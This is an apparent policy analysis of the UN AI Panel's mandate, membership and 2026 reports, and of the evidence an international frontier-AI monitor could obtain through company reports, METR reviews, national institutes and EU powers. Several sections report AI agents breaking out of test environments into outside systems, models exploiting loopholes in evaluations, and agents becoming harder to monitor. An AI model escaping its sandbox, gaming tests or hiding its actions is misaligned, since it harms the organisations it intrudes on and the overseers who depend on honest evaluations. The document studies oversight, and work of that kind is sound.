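| Donations | Voluntary, from governments, companies, foundations and others, and made public |
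| Future | The Assembly "may" decide at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, whether the Panel continues |

The main limit on the Panel is that its assessments must consist of "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Assembly gave it no power to test models, demand documents or question companies' staff. But the Assembly did not define "research", so the Panel could later use companies' own disclosures about an incident as well as published studies.

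The Panel's freedom to issue briefs has mattered because the Panel alone decides when a brief is needed and what it covers. At the June 2026 briefing to the Assembly, co-chair Maria Ressa listed subjects under discussion, including the environment, child safety and financial markets. Neither of the two briefs published since then is about a subject she listed.

The ban on military subjects is harder to apply. According to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio said the Panel had left out military applications but would cover attacks by criminals and terrorists. A model that finds flaws in software is as useful to an army as it is to criminals, so the Panel can describe the capability but not its military use, even though armies are among its most important users.

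Resolution 79/325 sets no end date for the Panel, and its use of the word "may" means the Assembly does not have to vote on the Panel's future. Opponents would need a majority in the Assembly to close the Panel, whereas a single veto closed the DPRK Panel. However, the members' terms end in early 2029, and the Assembly would have to appoint their successors.

### What changed between the drafts

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which took eight months according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*. Under an outline the UN published in February 2025, a selection committee would have overseen the nominations. The final text has no such committee and leaves the list of candidates to the Secretary-General, which gives that office more influence over the membership.

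A draft from March asked for "timely and responsive outputs, including one annual report", as quoted in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. The Initiative proposed that each working group report every six months and be allowed up to three experts with industry ties. The Assembly settled on one report a year plus briefs and set no limit on industry employees beyond the general cap of two per affiliation.

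In June, a revised UN draft said that support for the Panel would draw on "UN system-wide capacities". The final version adds the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, a group of UN bodies with an interest in AI, as a source of support. By 17 July, another UN draft had the clauses on co-chairs, working groups and briefings to the Assembly in almost their final form.

Governments fought harder over the Panel's independence than the drafts show. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc of developing countries, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that his side wanted governments to have a limited channel for guiding the Panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. He says rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Under the final text, the Secretary-General is asked to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations, and governments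 can give their views at the briefings. These provisions look like a small concession to the developing countries.

Governments also couldn't agree on detailed operating principles, so they adopted what Oweke calls a vague resolution. They set no rules for how the Panel should make decisions, review drafts or handle a member's conflict of interest. In the IPCC, governments set these rules themselves.

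### The vote on the forty names

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. About one applicant in 65 was selected. The 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Seven of the 40 are nationals of the Security Council's five permanent members, a much smaller share than on the DPRK Panel, where those countries' nationals held five of the eight seats.

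The Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the South Centre (2026), a research organisation of developing countries. Another 72 member states did not vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* quotes the US representative, Lauren Lovelace, calling the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate and that the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

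The charge of overreach is weak, because the Panel has no power to make rules and the United States had let the resolution pass without a vote six months earlier. The complaint about transparency is stronger. Secretary-General António Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates, but the resolution did not require him to explain why he chose these 40. A selection committee like the one proposed in February 2025 might have made the choice easier to defend.

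Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Ukraine and the United States both had to state their objections openly in the Assembly, and neither succeeded. In a sanctions committee, either objection could have blocked an appointment without any public explanation.

### Staff and money

At the end of its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists 21 people who supported its work. Nine, including the coordinator, Amandeep Singh Gill, belong to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and handled coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Another nine, from five other UN bodies including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, served as rapporteurs. The remaining three, from the United Nations University, helped with editing and drafting.

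These three drafters answer to the Panel on the content and language of its texts, and to their university on administrative matters. They also follow the secretariat's timetable and rules for sharing drafts. Some sanctions experts thought UN editors weakened their wording. This arrangement should make that harder, but it does not cover the rapporteurs, who work for agencies with their own AI programmes.

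According to Oweke, governments wanted the UN to have a smaller role than this, limited to administration and logistics, with no say in the Panel's procedures or the content of its reports. They wanted this because UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and some give governments self-serving advice. Governments were also unwilling to make the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies the secretariat, so they turned to the Inter-Agency Working Group.

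The Office coordinates the secretariat anyway. The UN describes the secretariat's role as "enabling", but that role includes "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", which goes beyond logistics. The requirement that the Panel request this support is a safeguard, as is the rule that the UN does not review or approve the findings. Oweke represented one side in the negotiations, and the resolution does not exclude the Office, so other governments may have understood the compromise differently.

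The Assembly gave the Panel no new money. The July report acknowledges contributions in money and in kind from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body, and says that the Panel could not have done its work without them. It gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether the Panel depends mainly on one donor. Each of the three countries has at least one national on the Panel, and together they have four. No AI company is listed as a donor, although the resolution would allow one to contribute.

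Panel members are unpaid. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American think tank AEI, warned that this could make it difficult to recruit experts from poorer countries whose institutions are short of money. The workload makes this concern more serious, since most members attended two or three meetings a week in the spring of 2026. The Panel did recruit members from every region, but they may not all have time to draft.

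### Members who work for technology companies

By Oweke's count, four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Nearly all governments said they wanted the Panel to be free of the industry's influence, but he doubts that it can be. The companies also fund much AI research, so even a university professor may depend on their money.

The companies know more about frontier models than anyone else, and a panel without their staff might misunderstand how developers train and test them. Four members can't outvote the other 36, and members with different employers have no obvious reason to act together. But a member could still persuade colleagues to soften a sentence about an employer's product without anyone outside the Panel knowing.

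At the June briefing, the European Union asked how the Panel would keep members' employers away from its internal discussions. Ressa called interest in the Panel's work healthy but distinguished it from interference. She said the Panel had confidentiality arrangements, continuing disclosure of interests, limited roles for support staff and strict limits on who could enter meetings or see documents. If members had concerns about undue influence, they raised them with one another.

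Outsiders cannot check most of these safeguards. The Assembly required donations to the Panel to be public but set no such rule for members' interests, and it did not say when a member must withdraw from a discussion. Like sanctions experts, the members have promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. That promise does more to keep members from following direct orders than to keep them from habitually seeing things as their employers do.

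### How the members agreed on a text

The Panel split into seven working groups, on subjects ranging from AI science to human rights. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join, and could read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions. In three months the Panel held more than 60 virtual meetings and one three-day meeting in Madrid.

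In Madrid the members discussed what would happen if one member's strong objection to a statement stalled the whole report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and either sign off or refuse, and that the report would record any refusal, but nobody refused. Bengio told the Assembly that no member could veto the majority's view. The DPRK Panel's consensus rule, by contrast, let a single expert hold up a passage.

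The July report says that its content represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that none of them has to endorse every point. At its launch, Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on", according to UN Transcripts. The second phrase overstates the agreement a little. If a sufficient majority could include a statement, some statements may go further than the most cautious members wanted.

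Ressa's broader point is still plausible. The most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation, which made the text more moderate. This resembles the caution that Brysse and colleagues found among climate scientists, although no government took part in the drafting. Ressa also said the members had only about a month and a half to write the report. They left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication.

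### The preliminary report of July 2026

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The report supports this with published measurements. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On a test of PhD-level science, the best models' scores rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%.

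The Panel gives much more space to uneven development than the *International AI Safety Report* does. It counts 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. More than 7,000 languages are in use, but developers build and test models for only a small fraction of them. But AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It prevented blindness there because an existing network of clinics could treat the patients it identified.

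Most of the report synthesizes existing studies, which are often hard to compare. For example, it cites a relative fall in employment of about 15% among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. The Panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only people aged 22 to 25, so part of the difference may come from whom the researchers studied.

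The Panel is less careful with probabilities in its report. It writes that the gap between capabilities and ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no likelihood or level of confidence. It also writes that if the current rate of improvement continues, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

It also comes close to breaking the rule against recommendations. The Panel writes that "proactive investment is needed" in systems for neglected languages and cultures, and that a Global Fund on AI, which Secretary-General Guterres had proposed, "may help". It does not tell any government to pay for either. But mentioning his proposal is awkward for a body whose secretariat he oversees, though there is no sign that his officials added it.

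Some governments wanted the Panel to make recommendations. In June the bloc of developing countries asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China said it hoped for practical ones. India, a member of the bloc, told the Panel to avoid prescribing policy and to give the benefits of AI as much attention as the risks. Bengio answered that the Panel did not make recommendations, because they would quickly politicise the Panel and make it harder to stick to the evidence. Ressa later said that this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

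### The September brief

The Panel's brief on the AI agents that broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face appeared about two months after the episode ended, much sooner than a yearly report could have. The Panel issued it as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York, and promised to keep earlier versions available when it revised the text. Readers will be able to see what changes, which is rarely possible with the 1267 Monitoring Team's reports. But Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than yearly reports.

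The brief combines a reconstruction of one case with research on misalignment, which is when AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) says that stopping the agents in that case is "no assurance" that people can reliably control more capable systems, especially as agents become harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do. The press release adds that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

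These are the Panel's own judgements about capability, intent and the direction of the danger, so this part of the brief reads more like a threat assessment than a synthesis. Unusually for a threat assessment, the intent is that of AI agents rather than a government or an armed group. The Panel also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a term that UN diplomats associate with joint action against threats to peace. The term is striking because the Panel is not allowed to discuss military subjects.

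According to the summary accompanying the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents*, the Panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It warned that uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Similarly, in 2011 the IAEA would neither accuse Iran of hiding nuclear material nor rule out the possibility.

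The Panel's refusal to predict is reasonable, since one incident and a young field of research are a poor basis for a forecast. Without making a prediction, the Panel could still have given a confidence level for each of its two explanations, as the Sudan panel did for its findings. In the press release, neglected cybersecurity practices are the "default interpretation", but training that can lead agents to adopt their own goals is the graver concern. The two explanations call for different remedies, because better network security would not correct an agent's goals. Confidence levels would have helped governments decide which to tackle first.

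The Panel again made no recommendations, but it reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with dangerous failures and offered measures such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny as options. It also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. Most readers will take that as an argument for sharing incident reports internationally, but the Panel left that conclusion to governments.

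### The November brief

The second brief, on how countries can build the capacity to use AI, came out just before a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. Its main finding is that countries don't need frontier models of their own. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel described three routes: using existing systems, adapting openly available models, or building new ones. The Panel also found that data had the highest value for reuse but attracted the least investment.

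The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* adds that systems designed for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. Models often perform worse in underrepresented languages, and in some of these languages users can get around safety protections more easily. A country can measure both problems itself using test questions written with native speakers.

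This brief responds to the requests that developing countries made in June, and is much closer to an ordinary synthesis than the September brief. It is doubtful that countries which take these cheaper routes can "sidestep many AI risks", as Xinhua reports the Panel saying. They may avoid some of the cost and dependence that come with frontier models, but the Panel wrote two months earlier that AI failures can cross national borders. A country that runs only a crop-disease model is still exposed to an agent that escapes from a laboratory abroad.

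The table applies the five-question test to the main findings of all three publications.

| Question | Preliminary report, July | Brief on agents, September | Brief on capacity, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the report name particular acts and actors? | Some companies and models, from published accounts | Yes, two companies and what the agents did | Examples of what countries are doing |
| Does it estimate with stated uncertainty? | Seldom; mostly other people's figures | No | In words only |
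| Does it judge capability or intent? | Capability, and AI systems' tendency to deceive | Both, for AI agents | Capability, of countries as well as models |
| Does it look ahead? | Yes, if current trends continue | Yes, through possible trajectories without dates | Hardly |
| Does it compare the finding with a threshold? | No | No | No |

### The critics' case

The most basic criticism is that the Panel's subject is not purely scientific. The July report describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political", but McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that how a country should attract investment, build computing capacity or govern AI is a political question, and that even deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk involves political assumptions. McNeil also thinks the Panel's claim to independence needs more support.

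McNeil's main example is how the report treats power. The Panel warns that a handful of companies and countries dominate AI, but also promotes its rapid spread in poorer countries. That spread would depend heavily on private investment and could strengthen the same companies. The Panel saw part of this problem. It wrote that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI "while losing practical control", and it discussed open models and joint projects between countries as alternatives. McNeil is right, though, that evidence alone is not enough to choose these remedies.

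Bengio's answer about recommendations only partly addresses this objection. Leaving the final choice to governments keeps the Panel out of many disputes, but the Panel still chooses which problems and options governments read about. The seven working groups reflect such choices. Bengio told the Assembly that the members had picked the themes most relevant to policy.

Critics also disagree about the Panel's purpose. AEI questioned whether it was meant to produce the best research on safe AI or to spread the benefits of AI more evenly. ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, feared that women and people from poorer countries would have only a symbolic role unless the founding text was explicitly based on human rights and gender equality. The membership is close to balanced, and one of the seven working groups covers human rights. The November brief suggests that the Panel regards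 AEI's two purposes as compatible, but its members are unpaid, so it can't fully pursue both.

UN officials have sometimes made the Panel's independence harder to see. A United Nations press release for the July report quotes Gill, who coordinates the secretariat, as saying that the realities it describes are now "independently verified". The Panel had weighed other people's research, but it had not verified those realities as an inspector would. At the launch, Guterres told governments not to wait to act, which was his own advice rather than the Panel's, and then left the room out of respect for the Panel's independence.

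Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel had relied on the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, for its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. When the Panel's publication and the Safety Report agree, that is therefore weaker evidence than if two independent groups had reached the same view.

The September brief is the best evidence in the Panel's favour so far. In it, the Panel's members criticised safeguards at one of the most powerful American AI companies within months of being appointed, and the UN had no right to stop them. The Panel could strengthen its case by publishing its members' disclosures of interests and its working rules. In June, Britain asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology. The co-chairs described how the members drafted the report but did not answer the question.

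## Where would a monitor of frontier AI get its information?

The UN AI Panel could write its September brief because OpenAI and Hugging Face had published accounts of the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. It had no power to demand more information than they offered. It also had no way to learn about an earlier break-in until Anthropic disclosed it. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside organisation's systems during a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company overlooked the incident until August at the earliest. Anthropic published its account on 9 September, two months after the Panel's first report.

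Any international monitor without legal powers could draw on published research, developers' own reports, incident reports, tests by national institutes, documents that a regulator obtains by law, and records of chips, power and data centres. Its information would be limited because developers control the best evidence in most of these sources.

### Research and company reports

Anyone can read and check published research. It shows how particular models behaved under stated conditions, but researchers outside the companies usually get a model only after its release. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

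Much of the relevant work also happens inside the companies. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that this makes it hard for outsiders to tell how fast AI progress is accelerating.

Developers fill part of the gap with reports on their own models. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks but do not show whether they follow those plans. Risk reports go further by using test results to argue that a company's models are safe enough. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers unreleased models, which outside researchers could not have described.

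The company chooses the tests and thresholds and decides what to leave out. In the August report, Anthropic listed changes it had made to its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may reflect better knowledge, but anyone comparing two reports must first check that both use the same thresholds.

A company's evidence can also be thin. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. One judgement about the model's capability rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

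### How withheld evidence changed METR's view

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. In the autumn of 2026 it published three papers on Anthropic, and each drew on material the public could not see.

In their 20 October paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the company was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

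Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of the report, and these led the three reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same verdict on the overall risk while trusting the monitoring too much. That mistake would matter more as models improved, because limited capabilities would then offer less protection.

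Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments and kept all its conclusions.

METR had much wider access for the two papers it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But after seeing a private version of the report and extensive other data, it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

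The other paper, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

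McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. A public monitor would have to respect this argument in some cases, but here the company under review decided how far it applied. Readers have to trust METR for much of the analysis, as they have to trust the 1267 Monitoring Team's use of secret intelligence.

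The reviews also came late. The August report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR published its view of the research risks almost four months later. AI advances so quickly that even a prompt outside review may describe models that the company has already surpassed.

### Incident reports

An incident report shows what a system did outside the conditions its testers intended. Developers hold most of the records, and the number of incidents they find depends on how hard they look.

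Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's work) from tests where it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. The fourth, the January incident, turned up after staff found an overlooked set of transcripts while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, from which a first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

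The wider search is reassuring, but outsiders cannot repeat it, and Anthropic relied on its own model to review the records of its models' behaviour. METR's involvement improved the count before METR published anything about the incidents, because staff had to gather the files.

Victims and testers can report incidents too. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Britain's AISI reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during its tests of Claude Mythos 5. Such reports don't rely on the developer to disclose the incident, but victims can report only the intrusions they notice.

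A monitor should not rank companies by the number of incidents they report, because the most careful company may report the most. About 400 scientists proposed a shared registry in October, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Such a registry would need common rules on what to search for as well as what to report.

### Tests by national institutes

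Government institutes can test a model before its release and choose the questions themselves, but they depend on the developer to supply the model. In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before and after release, but these were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

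AISI in London also relies on voluntary agreements, so developers can withhold models from it. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access, although American testers had received the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. OpenAI, by contrast, had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

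Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited the change to a recent summit with King Charles III that got ministers and technology executives talking. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but that Narayan did not name all the models it had received. When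 reporters asked how long the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Both governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They issued joint guidance in 2026 and have run joint tests to compare their methods. The network can make different institutes' results easier to compare, but it has no access rights of its own. In September the American government asked companies to keep their models from a fellow member.

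A test can mislead even when the institute has full access. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a high score may not reflect the skill the testers meant to measure. Ryan, summarising Anthropic's advice in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that results can change when testers switch from multiple-choice to open questions, or merely reorder the possible answers. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a user in crisis.

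A monitor that collects such results therefore needs the test questions, settings and scoring rules. Without these details, a statement that a model is safer than its predecessor means only that it did better on a set of tests someone designed.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has been able to compel developers of general-purpose models to provide information since 2 August 2026, when its AI Office gained enforcement powers over them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that, under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require documents and any other information needed to show that a developer complies. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn that wrong, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines.

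If the answers are not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model and request technical access, including to source code. This power is the closest thing in AI to the IAEA's right to inspect a plant.

This was a large change from earlier in the year. In May the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access, while OpenAI had volunteered to provide GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. AISI had already tested Mythos under its voluntary arrangement. For a while, good relations with a company secured more access than the EU's law, whose enforcement powers had not yet begun.

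The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market, and the Commission did not name the recipients. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

The Commission learned of the summer's break-ins from OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials said that each company had informed them before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In October the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that their replies arrived on 24 November.

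Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some think it applies only to models on the market. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Article 55 supports a broader reading, because it requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development.

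The answer affects how early the Commission can learn of a danger. On the official's reading, the Commission could demand evidence about a test only after the test had gone wrong, while the broader reading would let it ask beforehand.

An international monitor would not automatically get any of this information, because the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Yoshua Bengio, for example, co-chairs the UN AI Panel and sits on the group of scientists that advises the AI Office. He may see evidence while advising the Office that he cannot use in the Panel's work.

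The table sets out who could obtain what in late 2026.

| Body | What it can obtain | Basis | Who could cut off the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI Panel | Published material and whatever companies volunteer | None | Developers, by not publishing |
| European Commission | Documents, and access to evaluate a model | AI Act | EU lawmakers, or a court that reads the Act narrowly |
| AISI | Models before release | Voluntary agreements | Developers, in practice also the US government |
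| American institute | Models before and after release | Non-binding agreements | Developers |
| International network | Only what its members choose to share | None of its own | Its members |

### Chips, power and data centres

AI developers treat their computing power as a commercial secret, so records from outside these companies are useful to a monitor. Chipmakers know what they have sold, customs and licensing offices know what has crossed a border, and power companies know how much electricity a site uses. Building permits and satellite images show where new data centres are being built.

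A monitor could use such records to estimate a site's computing capacity, as an example with invented round numbers shows. Suppose a data centre draws 300 megawatts and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. The site can then run about 200,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the site performs 8 × 10^19 a second.

As adopted, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This data centre could do that much work in about 35 hours. A monthly electricity bill would show that the owner could have trained such a model many times over, but not whether it did, since it could have used the same chips to answer customers' questions all month.

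Hardware records give an upper limit on how much computation a developer could have used. They are more useful for identifying which companies and countries to watch than for judging what any model can do. The limit also becomes harder to interpret as training methods improve, because the same number of operations then produces a more capable model.

### Secrets and specialists

A monitor that gained access to developers' confidential records would have to protect them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to give outside evaluators access like an employee's and let them publish their reasoning. METR was the first to start under these terms, in October.

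This is harder for an international team. A government normally checks its own citizens before giving them secret information. No international body can issue a clearance that every government accepts, so staff from different countries might be unable to discuss the evidence with one another. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If a similar order covered testing, it would exclude 38 of the UN AI Panel's 40 members.

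Pay also limits whom a monitor can hire. The Panel's members are unpaid, and UN rules keep sanctions experts' fees as low as possible. Leading AI companies pay senior researchers far more than public bodies usually can, often partly in shares. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The rule is sensible, but it excludes many of the people who know the systems best unless they sell their shares. Borrowing employees from the companies would be cheaper, but it would recreate the divided loyalties that damaged UNSCOM in Iraq.

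Personal ties between a monitor's staff and AI companies are harder to regulate. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

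Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its autumn papers on Anthropic. METR publicly criticised the company in those papers despite their ties, although nobody can know whether a reviewer with weaker ties would have been harsher. The objection about authority is stronger. METR's access depends on Anthropic's own commitment, and a White House accord in which several companies pledged to work with outside evaluators has no formal means of enforcement.

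Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators makes the results less dependent on one small professional circle, but Anthropic still chooses every evaluator.

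## What happens after a monitoring report is published?

Even a monitor with good information depends on others to act on it. Governments can put people and companies named in a report on a sanctions list, which is called designation. National authorities can investigate, seize goods or send people home. Banks and companies can stop dealing with a named firm without waiting for an order. Politicians, journalists and campaigners can cite the findings in public debate.

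### Why few investigations ended in designations

The DPRK Panel had the most direct route to a designation because it reported to the committee that kept the North Korea sanctions list. Its investigations rarely led to new names on the list, which former members blamed on a "wide range of issues," according to NK News. The committee's consensus rule was a large obstacle by itself because it let China and Russia block names.

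The committee can still agree on small matters. On 13 November 2026 it amended one entry on its sanctions list, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). An amendment can help a bank recognise someone already under sanctions, but it doesn't place anyone new under them.

Publicity without a designation did not always stop the companies that the panel exposed. The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea (2019) wrote that Glocom, a seller of military radios, and the Malaysia-Korea Partners Group were still operating worldwide despite its earlier reports on them. They may have lost some business because of those reports. The panel also wrote that people acting for North Korean banks worked in at least five countries "with seeming impunity", and that a North Korean intelligence agency was moving money from accounts closed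 in the European Union to banks in Asia. Those closures would have seemed more effective than they were to anyone looking only at Europe.

### Results that panels do not publish

Some effects of monitoring never appear in a report. The arms experts whom LeBrun and Rigual interviewed gave examples of how monitoring had raised the cost of breaking an embargo, and thought it had probably prevented some kinds of violation. They also described results from working with prosecutors, police and other national authorities during an investigation. Some thought simply being visible in the country deterred offenders.

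These results are compatible with the same experts' low rating of how states responded to their findings, because a prosecutor may act on a private tip while the foreign ministry ignores the published report. But the people describing these successes were judging their own work, and there is no record of shipments that were never sent. The experts also asked researchers not to judge panels only by whether arms flows fell. That is fair, since a new offensive can increase demand for weapons whatever a panel does, but it removes the most obvious test of whether a panel worked.

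### What the MSMT counts as a result

The MSMT keeps its own record of responses in Annex D of its September 2026 labour report, headed "Actions Resulting from MSMT Reporting". The heading implies that the reporting caused the actions, but the way the team collects its evidence is a reason for caution. The team promises to publicise the efforts of countries that send proof of action, so a government has a reason to present something it was already doing as a response, and the team has a reason to accept it.

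The MSMT credited Laos with a meaningful step after the team's October 2025 report, but it is hard to tell whether the report deserves credit for that step. The Laotian government told the team that the North Koreans in question had all left by 2025. If they left before October, the report cannot have caused their departure. The report did lead to the MSMT's inquiry, which led to a public answer that included numbers. This effect is smaller than a repatriation, but the evidence for it is much better.

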